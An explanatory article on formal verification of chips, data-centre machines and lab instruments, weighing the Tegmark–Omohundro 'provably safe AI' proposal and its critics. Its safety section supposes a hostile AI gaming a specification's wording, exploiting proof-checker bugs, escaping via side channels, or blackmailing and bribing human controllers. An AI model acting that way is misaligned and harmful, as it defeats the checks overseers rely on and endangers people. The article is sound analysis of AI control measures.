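# Formal Verification of Hardware: What Can Be Proved About Chips, Data-Centre Machines and Laboratory Instruments

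## Proofs, models and the layers of a machine

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case that a mathematical description of the system covers. Computer scientists worked out the method for programs in the 1960s, and by the 1980s researchers were applying it to microprocessors. Some compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries now have proofs. Formal verification also uncovers faults. Formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, helped find a way for an attacker to impersonate a client, as Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recounts.

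A newer proposal would extend formal verification to physical devices: processors, the machines in AI data centres, and laboratory instruments such as benchtop DNA synthesizers, which make DNA to order. How far this can go depends on what the proof describes, because a proof applies directly only to a model of a device.

### Proof and test

A tester runs a system on chosen inputs and checks the results. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a rig that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Someone who proves the adder correct covers every pair at once by showing that each stage adds two bits and a carry correctly and passes the right carry to the next.

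An experiment from April 2026 applied both methods to one program. A team of AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs. They had also proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and had another AI agent attack the code with fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of mutated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory error in the verified code. Outside that code, it had found a crash in the archive reader, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in the C++ runtime that every Lean program depends on.

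The runs alone would have been weak evidence that the code was sound. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out that fuzzing gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state that the fuzzers missed, which is extremely unlikely for any non-trivial program. A theorem about the code covers every state the code can reach, but it does not cover anything outside that code.

### What a proof consists of

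A *specification* is a statement, in a formal language, of what a system must always or never do. A *model* is a mathematical description of the system, as distinct from the physical system itself. A *proof* is a logical argument that the model meets the specification. A proof can have millions of steps, so a program called a *checker* examines each one. Designers keep checkers small because trust in the proof depends on them.

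Proof checkers sometimes fail. On 28 July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for an error that let a malicious program get the checker to accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the error to faulty code rather than faulty logic, and adds that Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the bad input. An honest user was therefore unlikely to encounter the error. Someone who accepts proofs from strangers has more reason to run a second, independent checker, although the second checker also had a bug.

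The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything. It includes the checker, the model, any tool whose output nobody checks, and the wording of the theorem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge cryptography, warns that a misstated theorem can pass the checker "while establishing nothing".

Security proofs also need an *adversary model*, which lists what an attacker can see, send, touch and change. The proof holds only against attackers who can do no more than the model allows. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a scheme for assuring cloud customers about where their rented machines run, specifies an attacker who controls the host's operating system, can intercept, alter or replay any message, and may have help from insiders with administrator access. It does not count the hardware's manufacturer as an attacker.

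### A laser behind a door

Suppose a cutting laser is in a cabinet with one door and may fire only when the door is closed. The model has two variables, the door (open or closed) and the laser (on or off), so there are four states. The specification forbids the state in which the door is open and the laser is on.

The machine starts with the door closed and the laser off. The four possible events are pressing the fire button, releasing it, opening the door and closing the door. By design, pressing the button turns the laser on if the door is closed and otherwise does nothing. Releasing the button turns the laser off. Opening the door turns the laser off in the same step, and closing it leaves the laser as it was. The table gives the next state for each permitted state and each event.

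| Current state | Press | Release | Open door | Close door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed, off | closed, on | closed, off | open, off | closed, off |
| closed, on | closed, on | closed, off | open, off | closed, on |
| open, off | open, off | open, off | open, off | closed, off |

None of the twelve entries is "open, on". The starting state obeys the rule, and every event that occurs in a state that obeys it leads to another state that obeys it, so no sequence of events, however long, can break the rule. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step is called an *invariant*. Twelve checks are therefore enough to cover all of the roughly 1.1 trillion different sequences of twenty events.

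Suppose the designer had forgotten to make the laser switch off when the door opens. A tester who pressed the button once with the door open and once with it closed would see the right behaviour both times. The proof would fail at one entry in the table, where the door opens while the laser is on, and the designer could see from that entry what to repair.

The proof leaves out how the controller detects the door. A real controller has access only to the voltage from a switch, and the switch can stick. To model this, we can add a third variable for the switch's reading and let the controller act on that. The same reasoning now shows only that the laser is off whenever the switch reads "open". A theorem about the door needs a hypothesis: *if* the switch reads "open" whenever the door is open, *then* the laser never fires with the door open. If we add a second switch and the laser needs both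 to read "closed", the hypothesis weakens to "whenever the door is open, at least one switch reads open", which is easier to believe but still has to be assumed.

A technician can defeat both switches by wiring each one's terminals together, so that it permanently reads "closed". The technician can also connect power directly to the laser. The model's "laser" variable represents only the controller's output, so it would then no longer show whether the beam is on. The theorem covers an adversary who presses buttons and moves the door in any order, but not one who opens the casing.

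### Design, device and requirement

There are three separate questions to ask about a machine. The first is whether the design meets its specification. A proof can settle this because the design model and the specification are both mathematical objects. The second is whether the device matches the design. The stuck switch and the added wire are examples of a mismatch, which only inspection, measurement and control over manufacture can address. The third is whether the requirement is the right one. If the cabinet is large enough to walk into, the laser can satisfy its rule and still blind someone who is inside with the door shut. A laser that never fires also satisfies the rule. The seL4 project, which maintains a verified operating-system kernel, says that formal proofs establish what you stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

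Harrison (2008), working at Intel, described the same picture in *Theorem Proving for Verification* as a chain from the actual system to the design model, the formal specification and finally the actual requirements. Formal verification covers only the middle link, between the design model and the formal specification. This limit was already causing trouble in the 1980s over Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Cohn, who had carried out the proofs, objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. Cohn argued that logic cannot be applied to a chip or an intention, that verification relates two models, and that nobody can prove either model is faithful.

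Viper's record supports all three points. One completed proof about the design compared two abstract models that used the same unexamined formula for the arithmetic unit, so it did not verify the chip's arithmetic. A proof about a more detailed model remained unfinished, and Cohn knew of none at or near the level of logic gates. The manufacturers seem to have built the device from different design documents than those Cohn studied. Errors found in the models were absent from the chips, which was lucky but also shows how loosely the models and chips were connected. The top-level specification omitted what happens when an operator resets the processor, so even a finished proof would not have ruled out a faulty reset.

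Cohn also swapped the names of two lines while translating a block diagram into logic, then derived plausible results from the wrong circuit. The mistake was found well into the proof, during an unsystematic look through the description.

### From application to instrument

Among other things, Cohn demanded that nobody call a system "verified" without naming the level at which it was verified. The table lists the levels of a machine from the top down, with the laser cutter as the example.

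| Layer | What it is | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The program that does the user's job | The cutting program never requests more than the set power |
| Operating system | Software that shares the machine among programs and keeps them apart | No other program can write to the interlock's memory |
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | The contract between software and processor: which instructions exist and what each does | No unprivileged instruction changes the memory-protection settings |
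| Register-transfer level (RTL) | A description, usually in the languages Verilog or SystemVerilog, of how a chip's stored bits change at each clock tick | The "laser enable" bit is 0 one tick after the door input reads "open" |
| Gates | The network of logic gates that a synthesis tool generates from the RTL | The gates compute the same function as the RTL |
| Layout | The shapes and positions of the transistors and wires | The drawn wires connect the gates as the gate list requires |
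| Silicon | The manufactured chip | Nothing directly; in a physical model, signals settle within one tick at stated voltages and temperatures |
| Circuit board | Chips, power supply and connectors | In the wiring diagram, only the door switch drives the door input |
| Instrument | The whole machine, with its motors, valves and shutters | If the shutter closes in 5 milliseconds and the door takes 100 to open a gap, no beam escapes |

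Each layer adds detail that the layer above left out. In the four-state model, the laser turned off in the same step as the door opened. At RTL it turns off one tick later, and someone has to show that this delay is harmless, which takes facts about shutters and doors from the bottom row.

Software proofs assume that the processor implements the ISA correctly, which processor proofs must establish. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) checks the RTL of a small processor with built-in memory protection against a formal specification of its instruction set.

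In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed a group of AI agents to take one modest design from application code through a verified compiler to a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open instruction set) and a finished layout. Lean checks the step from the specification to the generated parts of the design. Below that, search programs look for any input on which one version of the circuit behaves differently from another. In the layout first submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from Lean-checked descriptions, and AI agents wrote the RTL for the rest. No chip exists yet, and the vendor estimates delivery in May 2027.

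Theorems about instruments tend to cover the commands sent to the hardware. *QCCDCert* (2026) presents a verified compiler for a quantum computer that shuttles charged atoms between traps. The compiler guarantees, among other things, that in every schedule it produces, an atom leaves a trap only from the end of its row. This guarantee assumes that the electrodes move the atom when the command arrives. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) similarly verifies program logic for the small processors inside devices such as cryptocurrency wallets, including a proof that no byte of a transaction goes missing before the user signs it. The code that carries out hardware actions stays in the trusted base, the part of the system assumed correct without proof.

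### Why software proofs rest on hardware

Every proof about running software uses premises of the form "after this instruction, the machine is in that state". These premises come from a model of the processor, and careful work on the software cannot make them true.

The seL4 kernel is the best-known case. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work checked the compiled binary on some processors, so the proofs for those processors no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct, but they still depend on the hardware. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must behave as the model predicts, be used within its operating conditions and be free from tampering. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor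 must also not overwrite the kernel.

Such premises have failed in practice, and Murray and van Oorschot give two examples. The first is row-hammer attacks, in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, although the usual model of memory lets a cell change only when something writes to it. The second is a two-line program that reads an array element only after checking that the index is in range. One could prove that the program disturbs only the parts of the processor's cache that hold its own variables. But many processors run ahead before the check has finished and disturb other parts of the cache too, and the Spectre attack, public since January 2018, exploits this. The proof would still be valid, but only for a processor that does not run ahead.

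One response is to use a far more detailed hardware model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, built a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, on top of the official formal model of RISC-V, with page tables, interrupts, disk transfers and power failures included. They proved properties of the compiled binary, so users of the proof still have to trust the proof checker and the hardware model, but not the compiler or the boot code. They also found eleven bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which is a reason to be cautious about a reference model before anyone has built a large proof on it.

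The other response is to prove the processor correct as well. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) prove a single theorem covering an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor. The system switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network commands. According to the abstract of their talk at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, they first built it from a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code, then replaced the hardware and the software separately and showed that each replacement worked with its conventional counterpart. This is some evidence, from outside the proof, that their version of the instruction set matches the one in real chips.

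Connecting a processor proof to a software proof also shortens the trusted base. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors at RTL, still relies on trusting about 700 lines that describe the instruction set and what it may leak, models of memory and the outside world, the proof checker, and the program that prints the circuit as Verilog. The proof covers the processor's own RTL, so that doesn't have to be trusted. Once someone connects a software proof, the instruction-set description doesn't have to be trusted either, because an error in it would stop one of the proofs from going through. The Verilog must still be turned into gates, a layout and silicon, and none of these theorems covers a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the finished chip.

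## The argument for provably safe hardware

A verification engineer normally finishes a proof before anyone switches the machine on. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers, drones and laboratory equipment should also check proofs while they run, and act only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They are worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that will eventually surpass the best people at tasks such as breaking into computers. Their subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI".

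The argument has five premises:

1. Capable adversaries will find any exploitable flaw.
2. A safety property with no proof has a violation. If no proof of safety exists, there is some way to make the system unsafe.
3. Nobody can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent they are.
4. Dangerous actions pass through devices that engineers can design to demand proof. An AI's computations do harm only when they lead to actions in the world.
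5. AI will make proofs affordable.

If every unproved system has a flaw and adversaries find every flaw, unproved systems will eventually fail. If proof can rule out an action and the devices needed to carry it out require proof, nobody can carry it out. The premise that proofs are practical to produce makes this a workable programme rather than a thought experiment, and it has held up better than the other premises. AI agents now write proofs about working programs, such as lean-zip, though people still have to decide what to prove.

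Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past every one of these checks.

### Proofs that travel with programs

A *provably compliant system* is any hardware, software or social system that provably meets a formal specification. *Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a specification when run. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis for modest properties such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another.

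A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before it acts. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that operates under such a contract. A *provable meta-contract* restricts how anyone may create or change other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure for amendments.

For example, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, would have a contract containing a specification that people have agreed on. An untrusted AI would write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The GPU would run the program only if a checker found every step of the proof valid. This is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional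 to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. They expect the deployed programs to be ordinary software, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn them into code.

The main attraction of the scheme is that a valid proof from a hostile AI is just as good as one from a friendly AI. But a hostile AI has every reason to look for programs that satisfy the wording of a specification and still do harm, and it would also exploit errors in the proof checker, like the recent one in Lean.

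Contracts for physical machines need information from outside the machine. A drone's contract might require a signed permit and a proof that the flight plan stays inside the permitted area. The proof covers only the plan, and the drone still relies on a receiver for its position, which someone could falsify by sending fake signals. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

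### What the completeness theorem gives

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a safety property without a proof can be violated. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that even the largest computers have finitely many states. The theorem applies to first-order logic, the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object". It says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A statement that has no proof is therefore false in at least one such structure.

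This is correct for a finite-state model, and it can be shown without appealing to Gödel. Suppose the model has N states, one of them the starting state, and a complete list of possible steps. The procedure starts with a set containing only the starting state, adds every state reachable from the set in one step, and repeats until nothing new appears, which takes at most N rounds. If the final set contains a forbidden state, tracing back the steps that reached it gives a violating run of at most N − 1 steps. Otherwise, the set contains the starting state and no forbidden state, and no step leads out of it. "The system is in this set" is then an invariant, and the list of checks is a proof. In the laser cutter, the set has three states and the proof has twelve checks. With the faulty door, the violating run is to press the button and then open the door.

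The completeness theorem alone gives less than this, because the structure in which the statement fails need not be the machine that the axioms were meant to describe. If the axioms omit what happens on a reset, as Viper's top-level specification did, the statement may fail only in a different machine that resets badly. Another problem arises if the machine has unlimited memory. Its program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and unlock a door if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the door never opens, but by Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem they cannot prove this, so there is neither a proof from those axioms nor a violation. The completeness theorem still supplies a structure in which the door opens, but only after a number of "steps" larger than any ordinary whole number.

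Finite memory removes this difficulty, but the number of states can still be enormous. A design with n bits of storage has 2^n states. Hickey's modest chip layout has 902 one-bit storage cells, so it has about 3 × 10^271 states, too many to list. A short proof often exists anyway, because one sentence can describe an enormous set of states, but this isn't guaranteed. Deciding whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. If every safe circuit had a proof of polynomial length, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be the same, which hardly any complexity theorist expects. Designers can try to avoid the hard cases by building only circuits they know how to prove safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for research into hardware that is easier to verify.

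A violation can also be possible in principle but take too long to occur in practice. Suppose a lock opens by mistake when a 128-bit counter fills up. The violating run exists, but at a billion ticks a second the counter would take about 10^22 years to fill.

Tegmark and Omohundro think it easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but much depends on the wording. If the specification says that an outsider never gets in on any possible run, no machine with a password can meet it, because the outsider may guess the password. For a random 128-bit key, each guess has one chance in 2^128 of being right. Cryptographers therefore prove that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny probability of success. For most systems in use, the proof also assumes that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard, which nobody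 has proved.

It is also a mistake to treat "nobody has found a proof" as if it meant "no proof exists". The theorem is about cases where no proof exists, but an engineer deciding whether to trust a machine usually knows only that nobody has found one. In a discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro put the point more cautiously, saying that systems built without security proofs will *likely* have vulnerabilities and that powerful AI is likely to find them. This is plausible, but the support for it comes mostly from the long record of security holes in unverified systems rather than from logic.

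The 2023 paper also contains a better argument for explicit proofs. It distinguishes between a world that turns out to be safe and one that people have good reason to believe is safe. An adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs, but cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. A proof therefore helps someone deciding whether to connect a machine, even if the machine would have been safe without one.

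### Symbols, starting conditions and bounds

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, first objects, much as Cohn did over Viper, that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check digital logic for the landing system against every legal input. The result covered design errors, but not a defective transistor, a short circuit or the descent through the atmosphere. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounted for roughly a fifth of the failure risk, so perfect software would leave about four-fifths of it.

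The example shows why verifying one component does not verify the whole mission. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers could extend proofs to some other parts, such as a valve or a parachute release, under stated physical assumptions.

Dickson also objects that predicting what a system will do takes more than perfect laws of physics, because it also requires the system's starting conditions, which nobody can measure in the cases that matter most. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) concede in a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow conservatively for what remains unknown.

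Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had raised the related doubt that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise the theory. For hardware, this is probably a smaller worry than models that oversimplify known physics. Row-hammer attacks, for instance, exploit known physical effects that simple models of memory leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification also require the system to stay within conditions where current theory is known to be accurate.

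In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro replies to the modelling objections that proofs only have to bound a system's behaviour, not predict it. One computes an *enclosure*, a region certain to contain whatever the system does, and shows that it does not touch the unsafe region.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this avoids the problem of starting conditions. Let x be its distance from rest, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of rest forever. This bound requires only an upper limit on the energy, not the starting position or speed. Friction removes energy, which widens the safety margin. But someone who shakes the table in time with the spring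 adds energy at every swing, and the weight eventually moves past 10 centimetres. The bound therefore holds only under an adversary model that limits the shaking.

Omohundro accepts this point for real engineering. A mechanical engineer's formulas for a steel beam assume ordinary steel, and an adversary who tampers with its manufacture can make them false. The formal models must therefore include ways the assumptions of higher-level models could fail. For row-hammer, Omohundro suggests modelling the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip, using the model to identify every dangerous access pattern, and then translating programs into equivalent ones that provably avoid those patterns. This would be much more work than the usual proof about a circuit, but it is a definite research task and does not require simulating a human body.

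### When the bounds become too wide

An enclosure can be correct but too wide to be useful. The simplest kind gives each quantity a lower and an upper limit, and calculates with these intervals. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a program computes x − x. The true answer is always 0, but interval subtraction treats the two x's as unrelated, so it returns the interval from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, which is −1 to 1. Omohundro gives this example and two remedies. One is to track how quantities depend on each other. The other is to split the input. If we divide the range of x into ten equal pieces, interval subtraction returns −0.1 to 0.1 for each piece.

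Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation. Ten independent inputs, each split into ten pieces, give 10^10 combinations to check. Intervals also grow with repeated calculation. If each of a hundred layers widened an interval by 50%, the last interval would be about 4 × 10^17 times as wide as the first.

A commenter in the same discussion argued that this would happen to any large language model in practical use, making the bounds vacuous, and that tracking every dependence would take exponential time. The commenter added that current AI hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding. An adversary who controlled the order of every addition could probably steer the model's output dangerously. A proof that covers every possible adversary must therefore allow for the worst ordering, even though engineers can reasonably treat the variation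 as random.

Omohundro conceded that trying to bound the behaviour of large neural networks may not be fruitful. Instead, the network would have to produce a small program or control rule, along with a proof that this program or rule meets the safety requirements. The commenter expected this approach to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people applied it to every potentially dangerous use of AI. It is less of a handicap for devices, because a laser interlock or a motor controller has few variables and its designer can choose rules that are easy to bound.

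### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with fifteen others, which places their proposal in a broader family of approaches. The paper defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows to what extent the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would give if they worked.

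| Component | A weak option | The most ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | No world model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

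The framework's guarantee can be weaker than the one in the 2023 paper. It may be a proof, but it may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier does more computation. A machine could therefore qualify despite a known chance of failure. The paper proposing the framework still argues that such an approach is necessary, but allows that researchers might get comparable guarantees by extracting understandable rules from trained AI systems.

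The framework is more careful about the world model. The model must cover all future effects that bear on the specification, preferably by allowing for more than can really happen. It must represent uncertainty, including cases where the probabilities are unknown, and someone should be able to monitor its assumptions while the system runs. Where people are involved, the model can include a class of possible behaviours, and the proof must then hold for each of them.

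One footnote shows how uncertainty about a model weakens a proof. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, this lower bound falls to about 37% in under twelve days. If ε is one in a billion, it is still about 97% after a year. It is hard to find ε for a real device. An adversary will seek out situations in which the model is wrong, so ε must bound the probability of error even in the worst situation the adversary can create.

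Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of writing assumptions down, though it doesn't make them any truer. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That inference is weaker, because a model good enough for an attacker to carry out one plan may not be good enough for a verifier to rule out all of them.

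### Safety of the whole system

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds supported the research but argued that none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including its social and technical surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds also proposed the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

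Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. In practice the two activities overlap a good deal, since an adversary model is a written account of what could go wrong. The objection is strongest where that account is bound to be incomplete, as it is for a laboratory where many people are doing new things.

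The same concern applies to the premise that dangerous actions pass through devices that can require proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to enforce the checks. Machines already in use have no such checks, and replacing them is slow. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* thought the programme would need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work, but called the human response "the great unknown". The 2023 paper also warns that AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. If a contract requires an officer's signature, a signature obtained by blackmail would still pass the check.

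Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that safety depends on the whole system, but draws the opposite conclusion. If a weakness at one level can spread to others, every level should have a formal model, and there should be proofs that the levels together meet the overall safety criteria. For self-driving cars, the analysis would have to include an attacker who takes over several vehicles and uses them to block roads. Manufacturers would publish certificates that anyone could check by machine.

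Some advocates of formal methods have since made more modest claims. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by the writer of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, accepts that proof does not close the gap between a specification and the real world. Nor does it rule out side channels, which are unintended routes, such as timing or power use, through which information leaks. The post therefore treats proof as one of several imperfect layers of defence, and says that earlier position papers "caused problems by taking the opposite stance". It supports a version of the scheme in which an AI can affect the world only through code that it has proved correct. The author thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape through side channels, and is betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous.

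The post also describes specifications for mechanical engineering as too easy to exploit, and favours work on software whose output depends only on its input. Omohundro told its author by email that it was better to try to close the gap between specification and world than to fully embrace layered defence. Closing that gap for hardware would require formal models of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering grounded in physics. Goldhaber and Omohundro list such models among the projects they would like someone to take on.

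## Proving that a chip computes correctly

Digital logic already has the kind of formal model that Goldhaber and Omohundro want for mechanics and chemistry, because engineers can load a chip's RTL, a description of its behaviour at each clock tick, directly into a proof tool. They most often prove *functional correctness*, meaning that the circuit does what its specification requires for every input. The specification can be as short as "the output is the sum of the two inputs" or as long as the definition of a whole instruction set.

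Testing cannot prove that a chip computes correctly, because there are too many possible inputs to try. The 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs of inputs, and an instruction that combines two 80-bit floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation) has 2^160. Testing is also slow before a chip exists, when it matters most, because engineers have to simulate the chip. Full simulations of Intel's Core i7 processor ran at two or three clock ticks a second, against 2.66 billion on the finished chip. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues estimate in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that all the simulation on a large server farm before manufacture amounts to a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

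### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed that it gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. The error was larger for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel's testers had already found the fault in May. It affected only about one in 9 billion random divisions, and Intel considered it trivial, but customers disagreed. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, and a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

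The Pentium does long division in base 4, so each step produces two bits of the answer. The circuit uses the leading bits of the divisor *d* and the current remainder *p* to pick a cell in a 2,048-cell table, which supplies the next digit *q*: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Later digits can correct an error in *q* of at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3, so *q* must be within 2/3 of *p/d*. The circuit then subtracts *q* × *d* from the remainder and multiplies the result by 4, which leaves the new *p/d* within 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 of zero. If every cell holds a suitable digit, this bound is an invariant of the division.

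Five cells held 0 when they should have held 2. If *p/d* is 2.6, the digit 2 makes the next ratio 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is within the limits. The digit 0 makes it 10.4, which is too large for later digits to correct. A proof that the divider is correct would have to show that the digit in each cell works for every remainder and divisor that can lead to that cell, and it would fail at those five.

Random testing would have needed about 27 billion divisions for a 95% chance of triggering the fault. A finished 60-megahertz Pentium could run them in about five hours. One computer simulating the chip at the speed of the later Core i7 simulations would need more than 11,000 years.

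Intel blamed a script that left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table by examining the transistors under a microscope, and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries lie along a boundary that follows the wrong mathematical line, which suggests an error in the mathematics rather than in the copying. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, said instead that engineers had shrunk the table, relying on a proof that turned out to be faulty. His account is probably untrue, because it traces the table to the earlier 486 processor, which did not have one.

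Intel first made a concerted effort to prove floating-point arithmetic correct on the Pentium Pro, as a one-off research project. By the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, the product team was doing such proofs itself, and it found a multiplication fault that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts, or once in 16,000 years at a billion attempts a second. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of the execution engine, the part of a core that does the calculations, has been standard in virtually all of Intel's Core projects for two decades.

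### Comparing two versions of a circuit

A synthesis tool turns the RTL into gates, and engineers then rework the gates to make them faster or smaller. *Equivalence checking* proves that the new version of the circuit computes the same function as the old one.

One stage of an adder has to carry a 1 to the next stage when at least two of its inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. One designer writes this as (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* OR *b*)). Another replaces the inner OR with XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, because the stage already has an XOR gate for computing the sum. An equivalence checker connects both versions to the same inputs and joins their outputs with another XOR gate. The versions are equivalent if this last gate can never output 1. They are equivalent here because OR and XOR differ only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and then "*a* AND *b*" makes both outputs 1.

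A verification tool can check a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight cases. For larger circuits, it writes the question as a logical formula and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. The solver sets one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible and never tries that combination again, which can rule out a very large number of cases at once.

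Most circuits also store bits, so the checker pairs each storage cell in one version with its counterpart in the other. It then shows that if all the pairs agree now, the outputs agree and the pairs will still agree after the next tick. This works well when the versions are similar, because the tool can match intermediate wires first and build on those matches. It gets harder when an optimisation moves storage cells. Intel uses equivalence checking to connect its RTL to the circuit schematics, but the method cannot show that the RTL was right, so two versions of the Pentium's divider with the same empty table entries would pass.

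### Searching for a run that goes wrong

A *model checker* takes a circuit and a property and automatically looks for a run that breaks the property. *Bounded model checking* covers all runs of up to *k* ticks. The tool makes a copy of the circuit's logic for each tick and connects the stored bits of each copy to the next. It sets the first copy to the starting state, leaves the inputs free, and adds the requirement that the property fail at some tick. It then gives the resulting formula to a SAT solver. A solution gives the inputs and stored bits at each tick of a run that breaks the property. If there is no solution, no run of up to *k* ticks breaks it.

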